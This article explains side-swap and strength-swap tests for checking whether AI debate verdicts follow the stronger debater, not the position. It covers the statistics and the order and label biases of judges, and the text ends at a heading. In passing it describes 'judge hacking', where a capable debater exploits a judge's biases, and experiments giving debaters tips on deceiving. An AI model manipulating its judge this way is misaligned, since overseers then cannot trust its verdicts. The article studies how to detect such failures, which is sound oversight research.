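# Side-swap and strength-swap tests of AI debate verdicts

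## What the tests check and why debate needs them

AI debate is a proposed method for getting reliable answers from AI systems to questions that the people asking cannot settle themselves. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposing positions, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a position. This choice is the verdict. A side-swap test repeats the debate with the debaters' positions exchanged. A strength-swap test keeps the positions the same but changes the capability of one or both debaters. Both tests check whether the judge still picks the same position. If the verdict follows the better debater, it is evidence about the debaters and is of little use for answering the question.

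### The proposal and its central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate to address a limit on training by human approval, which works only as long as a human can tell a good answer from a bad one. When the human cannot, a second system might point out flaws in the answer, and the first might point out flaws in those objections, until the dispute comes down to something the human can check. In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge names one debater the winner, and the other loses.

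They illustrate this with a choice of holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but didn't need to, because each debater had a reason to look for such points.

Debate rests on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An informal game with photographs, described in the paper, shows why this might be so. Only the debaters see the picture. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and marks the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that it shows a dog, says the green patch is a blade of grass. He now has to defend a second lie, because grass would also show green above or below the patch. Each lie needs further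 lies to support it, and the opponent only has to refute one of them.

They say themselves that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter. A theoretical follow-up, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), contrasts a match of Go, which can be viewed as a debate about whose strategy is better, with debates in which misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. Experiments since then have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. On code and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports gains over hearing a single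 advocate only when the critic was better at the task than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them like testimony.

In 2018 the debaters chose their own answers and could even agree. In most later work, researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. This makes a clean swap possible, because the tester can assign the same model the opposite answer.

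### Questions without an answer key

All the accuracy figures above depend on an answer key, an independent record of which position is correct. Khan and colleagues could build one because their questions were about short stories, so anyone with the story could check the verdicts against it. The debaters had read the stories, but the judges had not. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after reading debates, against 60% without debaters. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

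Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge cars for entering its centre. Parts of the dispute are factual, such as how far traffic would fall or what the cameras would cost. But the decision also involves weighing cleaner air against the cost to a commuter who has no bus, and there is no answer key for checking the judge's verdict on that. This makes it a contested question, meaning one of value, policy or judgment that has no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran debates on moral dilemmas and disputed opinions and acknowledged that they could not compute judge accuracy for them. Amodei and Irving had already asked for tests on value-laden questions when they announced the method in OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018), where they conceded that human judges might be biased and "believe whatever they want to believe".

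A tester can still measure who wins. Khan and colleagues define a debater's persuasiveness by how often the judge picks its answer, which takes no answer key. But a judge who rewards the better advocate, whichever answer it defends, would also give that advocate a high win rate. In the holiday example, the judge would have chosen Alaska if Bob had not thought of expedited passports, so the verdict depended on what Bob could remember. The original proposal assumes debaters of about equal strength to limit this problem.

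A cruder version of the worry does not involve good arguments on either side. People judge partly by prior beliefs and biases, and a capable debater may learn to exploit them. Carro and colleagues named this failure "judge hacking", the term now used in the literature. It would show up as falling accuracy on a reading-comprehension test, but on the city's question nobody could detect it without changing the debaters and checking the verdict again.

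### One debate and its side swap

The city has two models available. One is stronger, meaning it was more persuasive when the tester watched the two compete on other questions. In the first debate, the stronger model argues for the charge, the weaker model argues against it, and the judge picks the charge. The council cannot tell whether the charge won because the case for it was better or because the model arguing for it was more persuasive. So the tester runs the debate again with the models' sides swapped. The two debates can produce four combinations of verdicts.

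| Verdict when the stronger model defends the charge | Verdict when the weaker model defends the charge | Winner of both debates | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Charge | The charge | Position-following |
| No charge | No charge | No charge | Position-following |
| Charge | No charge | The stronger model | Debater-following |
| No charge | Charge | The weaker model | Debater-following |

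If the charge wins both, the debate to look at is the second, in which the charge had the weaker advocate and won anyway. At first sight the judge found something in the case for charging that the stronger model could not argue away. If no charge wins both, the same reasoning applies to the first debate. (A judge who had made up its mind beforehand would produce these results too, so they are welcome without being conclusive.)

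The test is designed to detect cases where the stronger model wins both debates. The council now has one verdict in favour of charging and one against, although the tester changed only which model argued for which side. This change in the chosen position is called a flip. If the judge's task was to find the better policy, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong, even if we can't tell which. The test can therefore be used on contested questions, because it compares two verdicts with each other and doesn't need the record that measuring accuracy would require.

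A double win for the weaker model is harder to interpret. It also counts as a flip, because the winning position changed when the models swapped sides. The weaker model may be the better advocate on transport policy, or this judge may prefer its plainer style. The result could also be luck, since a judge who tossed a fair coin would produce each of the four results a quarter of the time. One pair of debates on one question is therefore weak evidence, so testers look at the share of flips over many questions.

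Researchers have used this procedure before, but mostly for the opposite purpose. Khan and colleagues swapped the debaters' answers to measure the debaters fairly, because some answers are easier to defend than others. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) gives the same reason for the swap. Averaging over both assignments removes the effect of the position from the score. In the 2025 experiments of Carro and colleagues, if one position wins every time on a question, whoever defends it, each debater scores one half. This counts as a draw when ranking models, but it is the most interesting result for the council.

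### Four ways to repeat a debate

A tester can repeat the city's debate in several ways, and they answer different questions.

A rerun keeps the same setup, with the stronger model defending the charge and the weaker model opposing it. The verdict can still change, because models usually write somewhat different text each time and the judge may also be inconsistent. If reruns alone change the verdict in three cases out of ten, a flip after a side swap is much less surprising.

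An order swap keeps the arguments word for word but shows the judge the opponent's text first or exchanges the labels A and B. Khan and colleagues found strong biases in their model judges, so they used an order swap and had the judges read every debate twice. The literature often uses "position bias" for a judge's tendency to favor a text because of its place on the page, and "position" here doesn't mean the stance a debater defends. This bias can look like either main result of a side swap. A judge that always picks the first text will favor the charge in both debates if the tester always prints the case for the charge first, and will favor the stronger model in both if the tester always prints that model's text first.

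The side swap exchanges the debaters and has them write new arguments for their new positions. The strength swap keeps the positions fixed and changes the strength of the debater on one side. Suppose two copies of the weaker model argue the two sides, and the judge picks the charge. The tester then has the stronger model argue against the charge and leaves the other side as it was. If the verdict changes, the cause is either the better advocacy or chance, and reruns would show which. The tester can also vary strength without changing models. Khan and colleagues also made debaters stronger by best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. Setting N to 1, 4 and 16 would give the city three strengths of the same debater.

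With a single fixed pair of debaters, the side swap and the strength swap are the same experiment. If the stronger model first argues for the charge and the weaker one against it, either swap leaves the weaker model arguing for the charge and the stronger one against it.

Side-swap and strength-swap tests differ once the tester can use more than one pairing of strengths. With several strengths available, the tester can keep the charge's defender fixed and raise the opponent's strength one step at a time, to see whether the verdict changes and how large a lead that takes. A side swap of one pair can't produce this series, because it only exchanges the two strengths already present. The tester can also give both sides the stronger model, or both the weaker one. A side swap of such an equal pair amounts to a rerun, because both sides already have the same model.

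Debates between equally strong models can change how one reads the city's result. Suppose the stronger model won both unequal debates, so that the side swap alone shows a plain case of debater-following. Suppose also that the charge wins when both debaters are strong and when both are weak. Then the judge leans towards the charge when the debaters are evenly matched, and the stronger model overturned that lean when it argued against the charge. That is still a failure, but a different one from having no lean, and the council might reasonably give some weight to the verdicts from the even debates.

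### Two instructions to the judge

So far the judge's task has been to find the better policy. At a school debating contest, the judge instead decides who argued better, and we would hope to see a fair judge pick a gifted speaker whichever side of the motion they argue. This pattern, called debater-following, is a fault only when the judge was asked which position is right. Even then, the judge may properly learn from a good argument, but the verdict shouldn't depend on which side happened to get the debater able to make it.

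Debate experiments have asked judges to pick the correct answer, to grade the debaters, or to do some mix of the two. The judge's instructions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) end by asking for the answer most likely to be correct. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing", which grades the debaters, but on truth. They would also let judges punish a debater exposed as misleading, even if that left the original question unanswered. This makes sense in training, where the verdict is a reward meant to shape the debaters. It suits the council badly, because one careless falsehood from the charge's defender could get the charge rejected. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the rule that judges must automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie.

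Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, most clearly distinguished how well a debater argues from how well the evidence supports its answer. A judge in his setting may think that debater A "did a much better job" and still report 50-50, because A never gave fully satisfactory evidence for its answer.

People find it hard to separate who argued better from which position is right. *This House Debates AI* (2026) evaluated a language model against human experts in Oxford-style debates. Five raters per debate said who had won, and the researchers recorded the raters' own stances before and after. Those stances tended to shift towards the side the raters had named as the winner, whether a human or the model had argued it. Instructions can make the two judgments even harder to separate. In 2025, Carro and colleagues told their model judge to determine which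 debater made the more convincing case and which stance was right, then asked for a single answer naming the right stance. If the stronger model wins from both sides under that prompt, a reader cannot tell whether the judge mistook good advocacy for a good position or just followed the instruction to determine who was more convincing.

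## How a swap separates the position from the debater

Some conclusions can be calculated from how often each kind of pair occurs over many questions, without any assumptions about the judge. Others require a model of how position and skill combine to produce a verdict.

### What a win rate implies about flips

Consider side swaps between a stronger and a weaker debater. Let P be the share of position-following pairs, in which the same position wins both debates. Let F_S be the share in which the stronger debater wins both, and F_W the share in which the weaker debater does. Every pair falls into exactly one of these groups, so P + F_S + F_W = 1, and the flip rate is F_S + F_W.

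Khan and colleagues report a different figure, the side-averaged win rate, which is a debater's share of wins over both assignments of positions. Call the stronger debater's rate w. This debater gets two wins out of two from every pair in F_S and none from a pair in F_W. From a position-following pair it gets exactly one, because it argued for the winning position once. So

w = F_S + P/2

Replacing P with 1 − F_S − F_W gives

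F_S − F_W = 2w − 1

The win rate therefore determines the difference between the two kinds of flip, but not how many flips there are. It does limit F_S and P. F_W can't be negative, so F_S is at least 2w − 1. The weaker debater's win rate, 1 − w, equals F_W + P/2, so P is at most 2(1 − w).

If a stronger debater wins 70% of its debates, it must have won from both sides in at least 40% of pairs, and the verdict can have followed the position in at most 60%. The shares are exactly 40% and 60% if the weaker debater never wins both debates in a pair. But the stronger debater would also win 70% of its debates if it won both debates in 70% of pairs and the weaker one won both in the other 30%, in which case no verdict survived the swap. A high published win rate can therefore show that many verdicts depended on the debater, even if the experimenters never counted flips, but a low one can't show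 that the verdicts were stable.

The extreme case is w = 0.5. Carro and colleagues read this value as parity between the debaters, but it is very weak evidence about the judge. Three invented judges would all produce it:

- One judge picks the same position in both debates of every pair, so P = 1.
- Another tosses a coin, so half the pairs follow the position and each debater wins a quarter of them twice.
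- A third always follows the debater, but prefers one model on transport questions and the other on medical ones. With equal numbers of each, F_S and F_W are both one half and P is zero.

The third judge gets the worst possible result on this test. When Khan and colleagues define persuasiveness, they assume that the debaters perform equally well across all questions, which rules this case out. To learn about the judge, a tester should drop that assumption and count the pairs.

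### A model with two quantities

Suppose a question has two positions, X and Y. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because effects on that scale can be added. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. A negative value means the other side is the favourite by the same margin.

Let m be the position advantage of X, which is the log-odds that X wins when the debaters are equally strong. Let d be the skill gap, the amount by which the stronger debater improves the chances of whichever position it defends. Then:

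- if the stronger debater argues for X, the log-odds that X wins are m + d;
- if the weaker debater argues for X, the log-odds that X wins are m − d.

X is the favourite in both debates only if m is larger than d, and Y only if m is below −d, so the more likely verdict stays the same after the swap only if |m| exceeds d. Passing the test therefore depends partly on the skill gap between the debaters. The same judge on the same question can give a stable verdict when one debater is slightly better than the other and an unstable one when that debater is much better.

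All the numbers in the table are illustrative and assume a position advantage of m = 1. The last four columns also assume that, given the chances of winning each debate, the two results in a pair are independent. In the second row, for example, the stronger debater wins both debates with probability 0.82 × 0.38, or 0.31.

| Skill gap d | X wins if the stronger debater argues for it | X wins if the weaker debater argues for it | Same position wins both (P) | Stronger debater wins both (F_S) | Weaker debater wins both (F_W) | Flip rate |
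|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 61% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 58% | 31% | 11% | 42% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 29% | 70% | 1% | 71% |

In the top row, the debaters are equally good, yet 39% of pairs flip. These flips happen by chance, because X wins only 73% of the time and two independent debates at those odds will often disagree. At d = 0.5, the choice of advocate moves X's chances by 20 points, but the flip rate rises by only three points.

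The side-swap flip rate is a blunt measure of the debater's effect on the verdict. Suppose X wins with probability p when the stronger debater argues for it and q when the weaker one does. On a single question, the side-swap flip rate exceeds the average of the rerun flip rates for those two debates by exactly (p − q)². At d = 0.5, reruns flip 30% of the time with the stronger debater on X and 47% with the weaker one on X. The average is 38%, and the side swap adds only about four points, which is 0.2 squared. The difference F_S − F_W equals p − q, the full 20 points, so a tester should split the flips by which debater won them rather than only add them up.

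A flip rate above 50% is more informative. If the judge has the same favourite in both debates, chance alone can bring the flip rate close to 50% but never above it. A rate above 50% on one question therefore means that the two debates have different favourites (d > |m|). An average above 50% over many questions means that this is true of at least some of them. An average below 50% doesn't show that it is true of none, because lopsided questions can keep the average low even when many of the close questions have different favourites in the two debates.

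The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of debaters. Raising m from 1 to 4 while keeping d at 2 lowers the flip rate from 71% to 12%. The skill gap and the judge's openness to skill haven't changed, but X now wins nearly every time whichever model defends it. The question set of Carro and colleagues mixed ambiguous moral scenarios with clear-cut ones, where one stance may be much easier to defend. An experimenter could get a low flip rate from any judge by using enough easy questions. A raw flip rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows how often verdicts flip on reruns and how large the skill gap was when measured on other questions.

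When we multiply out the model's probabilities, the ratio of F_S to F_W is e^(2d), which depends only on the skill gap d. In the second row of the table, this ratio is 31 to 11, or roughly 2.7, and half its natural logarithm equals the skill gap of 0.5. This ratio holds even when a tester pools questions with very different position advantages, as long as the skill gap is the same on all of them. The position advantage m can be estimated from the pairs that don't flip, where the ratio of double wins for X to double wins for Y is e^(2m).

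The swap can't split m into parts. Better evidence for X raises m, but so does a judge who favored X beforehand, and the debaters' own leanings can raise it too. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. If both models hold X, both argue for it better than they would argue for Y, and this advantage is included in m in both debates. If one holds X and the other holds Y, both have the advantage in one debate and neither has it in the other, so it cancels, assuming it is the same size for each model.

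### Testing whether the stronger debater wins more of the flips

Some imbalance between F_S and F_W will occur by chance. The standard check is McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no data. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) mentions crossover clinical trials among the test's uses. In these trials, each patient takes both treatments in turn. A side swap has the same form, with the question in place of the patient.

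Here is an invented example that matches the second row of the table. A tester runs 200 pairs. In 116 of them the same position wins twice, in 62 the stronger debater wins twice, and in 22 the weaker one does. If the debaters' skill made no difference, each of the 84 flips would be equally likely to go to either debater. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

(62 − 22)² / (62 + 22) = 1600 / 84 ≈ 19

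Under that assumption, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and reach 19 less than once in 50,000 times, so the tester can be confident that the stronger model's skill is affecting verdicts.

The calculation leaves out the 116 position-following pairs. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which uses the same test to audit video question-answering systems, explains that items on which both arms of a comparison agree carry no information about which arm is better. The test still works when the position advantage varies from none on one question to very large on another. Fagerland and colleagues note that the statistic is the same whether one assumes common probabilities for all pairs or lets each pair have its own.

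When there are few flips, the choice of test version matters. The chi-square version is an approximation. The exact version, traditionally advised for small samples, computes the chance of a split at least this uneven from fair coin tosses. Fagerland and colleagues instead recommend the mid-p test, a compromise that counts the observed split at half weight. In one of their medical examples, the discordant pairs split 7 to 1, and the p-value is 0.034 with the approximation, 0.070 with the exact version, and 0.039 with the mid-p test. Across 9,595 scenarios with no true effect, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5%. The approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though by very little, and the exact version was so conservative that it missed real effects. The mid-p test is a sensible default for a side-swap test with a few dozen flips.

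The advocate's skill can have a statistically significant effect without deciding most questions. In the invented example, the judge's verdict stood in 116 of 200 pairs. With enough pairs, even a skill effect too small to matter could produce a significant result. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the judge is unaffected by who is arguing, because the test compares F_S with F_W. The judge who always follows the debater but has different favourites on transport and medicine would pass McNemar's test perfectly even though every pair was a flip.

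### How many pairs a small effect needs

Before running anything, a tester can work out how many pairs would probably be enough. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for comparing two models on the same benchmark questions, and it carries over directly. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the number of pairs is about

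7.85 × (F − δ²) / δ²

where F is the flip rate and δ is F_S − F_W, or 2w − 1. Because δ enters squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If 42% of pairs flip, as in the illustration, the requirements are these:

| Stronger debater's win rate w | F_S − F_W | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 points | 75 |
| 0.55 | 10 points | 322 |
| 0.525 | 5 points | 1,311 |
| 0.51 | 2 points | 8,234 |

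Each pair requires two full debates, not counting reruns. In Kotawala's worked example, one model scores 65% and the other 60%, their results on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, and the comparison needs 1,028 pairs. In a side swap, these scores would correspond to a position that wins 65% of the time with the stronger advocate and 60% with the weaker one.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest effect that a finished experiment could have detected. The video audit does this by multiplying 2.8 by the square root of the discordant share divided by the number of items. In its example, 35 of 200 items are discordant, and the smallest effect it would detect 80% of the time is 8.3 points. With 84 flips in 200 pairs, the same calculation gives nearly 13 points, or a win rate of about 56%. A judge with fewer chance flips therefore lets the tester detect smaller effects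 with the same number of pairs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), on sample sizes in language-processing research, likewise notes that the power of a paired comparison depends on how often the two arms agree, as well as on the size of the effect and the test set. A tester planning an experiment therefore has to guess P in advance, most obviously by running a small pilot.

Two mistakes can make a sample look bigger than it is. Kotawala found that with three of five common calculators, a user who takes the sample size for unpaired data and applies the textbook correction for pairing gets half the pairs they need, 515 instead of 1,028. The other mistake is to treat related questions as independent. When Kotawala did this on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, four of nine comparisons between neighbouring models had too small a sample, and the number rose to six when he allowed for questions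 from the same subject behaving alike. The risk is at least as great for debates. Ten side swaps on each of 20 questions aren't 200 independent pairs, and if most of the questions are about transport, the result may only hold for transport.

### The full strength swap

A full strength swap adds the two even matches to the two unequal debates of a side swap, so each question gets four debates. Statisticians call this a two-by-two design because X's defender and Y's defender can each be strong or weak.

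The even matches matter because m may depend on skill. So far the model has assumed that X has the same advantage whether both debaters are excellent or both are mediocre. The next table drops this assumption. Each entry is the chance that X wins, and the numbers are again invented.

| Defender of X | Defender of Y | Constant advantage | Advantage grows with skill | Advantage shrinks with skill |
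|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 73% | 62% | 82% |
| Strong | Weak | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Weak | Strong | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Strong | Strong | 73% | 82% | 62% |

The two middle rows are the side swap, and each has the same value in all three columns. A tester who ran only those debates would compute m as the average of the two log-odds, 3 and −1, and get 1 every time. In the second and third scenarios, that figure is the average of two quite different leans, one for weak debaters and one for strong. Only the even matches distinguish the three scenarios. When the effect of the position depends on the debaters' skill, as it does in the second and third scenarios, statisticians call this an interaction.

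Suppose X is the city's congestion charge and its advantage grows with the debaters' skill, meaning better debaters gain more from arguing for the charge than against it. This is encouraging, because skilled debaters should find more good arguments for a sound position. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern on questions with known answers, where defending the correct answer gave a larger advantage to more persuasive debaters. But the city's question has no known answer, and the advantage might also grow because the judge has a weakness that favours the charge and only the stronger model can exploit it. If the advantage shrinks instead, the weaker debaters may have missed the best arguments against the charge, so the council has a reason to discount any lean in the verdicts from their debates.

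The four debates also allow a check on whether an improvement in a debater's skill has the same effect against any opponent. If it does, the strong-strong result on the log-odds scale should equal the sum of the two unequal results minus the weak-weak result, even when skill helps one position more than the other. In the second scenario that is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, or 82%, which matches the table. A different result would mean that the effect depends on the opponent. For example, a misleading argument might win easily against a weak opponent but fail against a strong one who can refute it, which is what advocates of debate hope will happen. The side swap cannot detect this because it never pits two strong debaters against each other.

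When pooling many questions, Khan and colleagues could let X be the correct answer throughout, but on contested questions X is only a label. If the tester assigns it at random, the leans towards X and Y cancel out in the average. To avoid this, the tester can rerun each question often enough to estimate its own lean or, with fewer debates, let X be whichever position won a separate batch of debates. The batch has to be separate because if the tester picks X from the same debates, some positions will get the label through a lucky win, and their advantage will then seem to shrink in every other condition.

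### The same model in sport

Sports statisticians have long dealt with this problem, since a football result also mixes the strength of the teams with the advantage of playing at home. Their basic tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and sets the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference between their strengths. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, but *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces the idea back to Zermelo in 1929. To allow for home advantage, statisticians add a constant to the home team's log-odds of winning. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver made the same adjustment for order effects in general, such as playing white in chess.

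The debate model has the same form. The skill gap d is the difference between the debaters' strengths, and m is the home advantage of whoever defends X. Each debate question has its own m, whereas a league usually has a single home advantage for all its matches. A judge's preference for the text printed first would need a separate term. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that when the order effect is large enough, the favoured player wins every contest regardless of ability. In debate, this would happen if the judge had decided before reading the arguments.

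Some versions of the sports models also let the advantage vary. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes one that gives each team one strength at home and another away. Khan and colleagues similarly give every debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets the advantage of the white pieces rise or fall with the players' average strength. He fitted this model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open. Excluding draws, white wins 54.5% of games between evenly matched average players and 55.4% between evenly matched strong ones. The difference is tiny, and the interval around the estimate reaches down to zero, so a constant advantage would be nearly good enough in chess. But chess players all start from the same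 board, while debate questions differ in how much there is for a skilled advocate to find, so the result is weak support for skipping the even matches.

Estimating a separate m for every question can take more than one pair of debates per question. Glickman notes that a competitor who wins every game has no finite strength estimate under the basic method, and the same is true of a position that wins both debates of its only pair. McNemar's test avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate m. A tester who wants to estimate the position advantages can run more debates per question or use a Bayesian version of the model, which starts from a moderate prior guess for each m and keeps the estimates finite.

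A tester can calculate d from published Elo ratings, the skill scores used in chess, because they are Bradley-Terry strengths on another scale. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so the illustrative gaps of 0.5 and 2 correspond to 87 and 347 points. The conversion is exact only when neither position has an advantage. Khan and colleagues fit their aggregate ratings to side-averaged win rates, which are closer to one half when one position has an advantage. With m = 1 and d = 2, the stronger debater's average win rate is 84%, which implies a gap of about 290 points instead of 347. A tester who uses these ratings will therefore tend to underestimate d, and then overestimate how easily a small lead in skill sways the judge.

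## Order, labels, length and chance: running the test properly

The formulas above assume that the two debates in a pair differ only in who defends which position. Other things can change too, such as whose text the judge reads first or how many words each side writes. Any of these can cause a flip or hide one, and most of the steps below are meant to control them.

### The procedure

To test a judge with the city's two models and a set of contested questions, a tester would:

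1. Measure the skill gap on separate questions of the same kind, using side swaps and the same judge.
2. Give both debaters the same prompt, apart from the position to defend, and leave out names and the letters A and B.
3. Generate new debates under both assignments of positions, with the debaters writing each round simultaneously.
4. Show every debate to the judge in both orders.
5. Rerun each assignment at least once.
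6. Count the four outcomes: a double win for either position or for either debater.

With one rerun per assignment, each question takes four debates and eight verdicts. Carro and colleagues collected 24 verdicts per question in their simultaneous debates, but these came from six pairings of models, two assignments and two orders. Each assignment was debated only once, so they could not measure how much chance contributed.

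The tester must measure the skill gap on separate questions, because otherwise they would be deciding which debater is stronger after seeing who won. If two equally good debaters share 84 flips, their totals will differ by about seven on average, and whichever debater came out ahead would look stronger. The same judge must be used for both sets of questions, because skill depends partly on who is judging. Khan and colleagues tested two of their weaker debaters with human judges and got very similar results for both, although model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart.

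Both debaters should also get identical prompts because instructions given to only one side can lead it to concede. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater on the wrong side tips on how to deceive, the judge's accuracy rose, but usually because that debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. Such concessions can also distort a side swap. If both models concede whenever they argue against the charge, the charge wins both debates in every pair and the judge looks stable without having weighed any arguments. The tester should therefore read a sample of the debates and count concessions separately. Even a shared prompt can favour one model, since some of the wording that Khan and colleagues developed on Claude did not help GPT-4-Turbo, so the test should use the same prompt that was used to measure the skill gap.

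If the tester reruns the whole debate, the verdict can change by chance, either because the debaters write different arguments or because the judge decides differently. To separate these two causes, the tester can also have the judge read one transcript twice in the same order.

When the two orders produce different verdicts, the simplest rule is to call the debate undecided and report how many such debates there were. Dropping them without saying so would make the judge look more reliable than it is. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links both order bias and run-to-run inconsistency to how close the two texts are, so the undecided debates will tend to be close ones, where skill also has the best chance of changing the verdict. Carro and colleagues instead averaged the four verdicts from each pair of debates into a score for each model. That score is the same whether a judge always picks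 the first text or always picks the same position.

### Why relabelling a transcript is not a side swap

A strength swap needs a new debate in which the weaker model writes its own case for the charge. Reusing an old transcript with the labels exchanged avoids the main expense, generating new debates, but it only swaps the order. Suppose the stronger model argued for the charge as Debater A. After relabelling, the case for the charge belongs to Debater B and comes second on the page, but the stronger model still wrote it. A judge who always sides with the stronger model would pick the charge both times and appear to pass.

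To swap the order, Khan and colleagues exchange the two answers and the two arguments in every round, so that Debater A still goes first but now defends the other answer. This works only if the debaters haven't referred to each other by letter or name. With names like Alice and Bob, even "his" or "her" would be wrong after the swap. Their interactive debates used such identifiers because human judges address the debaters directly, so they had to run those debates again in the other order.

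*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* always used new debates for the reverse order. The same model argued both sides in its main experiments, so this combined an order swap with a rerun, and either could have changed the verdict.

### Order and labels

The damage from order bias depends on how the tester arranges the texts. In this invented example, the debaters are equally strong, X has a position advantage of 1 on the log-odds scale, and the judge gives a bonus of 1 to whichever text comes first.

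| Layout | X wins when model 1 defends it | X wins when model 2 defends it | Same position wins both | Model 1 wins both | Model 2 wins both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order bias, for comparison | 73% | 73% | 61% | 20% | 20% |
| Case for X always first | 88% | 88% | 79% | 10% | 10% |
| Model 1's text always first | 88% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Random order each time | 69% | 69% | 57% | 21% | 21% |

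Always putting the case for X first makes the judge look steadier than it is. Always putting model 1's text first gives the same figures as a skill gap of 1, even though the two models here are equally skilled.

Random order avoids both errors, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* recommends it as sufficient, reporting that using both orders left mean accuracy unchanged and only slightly reduced its variance. This is sensible advice for an average over many questions, but a side-swap test counts flips within pairs of verdicts, and random order adds flips by chance. In the table, flips rise only from 39% to 43%. With an order bonus of 3 they would reach 49%, close to what a coin toss produces, and the test could detect very little. Judging both orders would at least reveal the problem, because most debates would come out undecided and the tester would know to find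 another judge.

Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy could change dramatically when only the order and labels changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo was affected most, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as biased as the human judges. They had expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be around 50% when it reversed its verdict. Its average confidence did fall, but they report that it stayed over 98% confident despite reversing in 25% of cases. It is unclear from their wording whether this means a quarter of all cases or a quarter of the reversals. In either case, high confidence in a verdict doesn't remove the need for the second reading.

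According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that model judges often agreed with humans but also favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output. Position bias is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. It was 3.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both exceeded the predicted limit of five.

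A judge can choose each slot equally often and still reverse many individual verdicts when the order is swapped. Across 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the order made verdicts inconsistent in 25% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% with Llama 3 8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average of 31% for eight judges comparing chatbot answers that contained advertising, and 24% for the best judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) may be the closest of these to a test on debate transcripts, because it used long texts. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 79% of pairs in one of its datasets. All of these rates include some chance variation, since a judge may change its verdict on a second reading in the same order.

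A tester can't look up the direction of a model's order bias, because it can differ from one test to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. With pairs of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model picked the second text both times in 273 of the 329 cases where order affected its choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such cases and picked the first text both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker lean.

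Labels can affect verdicts independently of speaking order. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 still favoured the Pro side after the experimenters shuffled both the labels and the order. An order swap cannot remove this preference, so it becomes part of the position advantage. One remedy is to run some debates on the reversed motion, "entry to the centre should stay free", so that opponents of the charge become the Pro side. The models in that paper are old and, according to its discussion, the biases may not persist in later ones. The design in *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) is useful because it varied the speaking order and the side labels in separate experiments, on 100 real and 100 fake news items.

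### Speaking second

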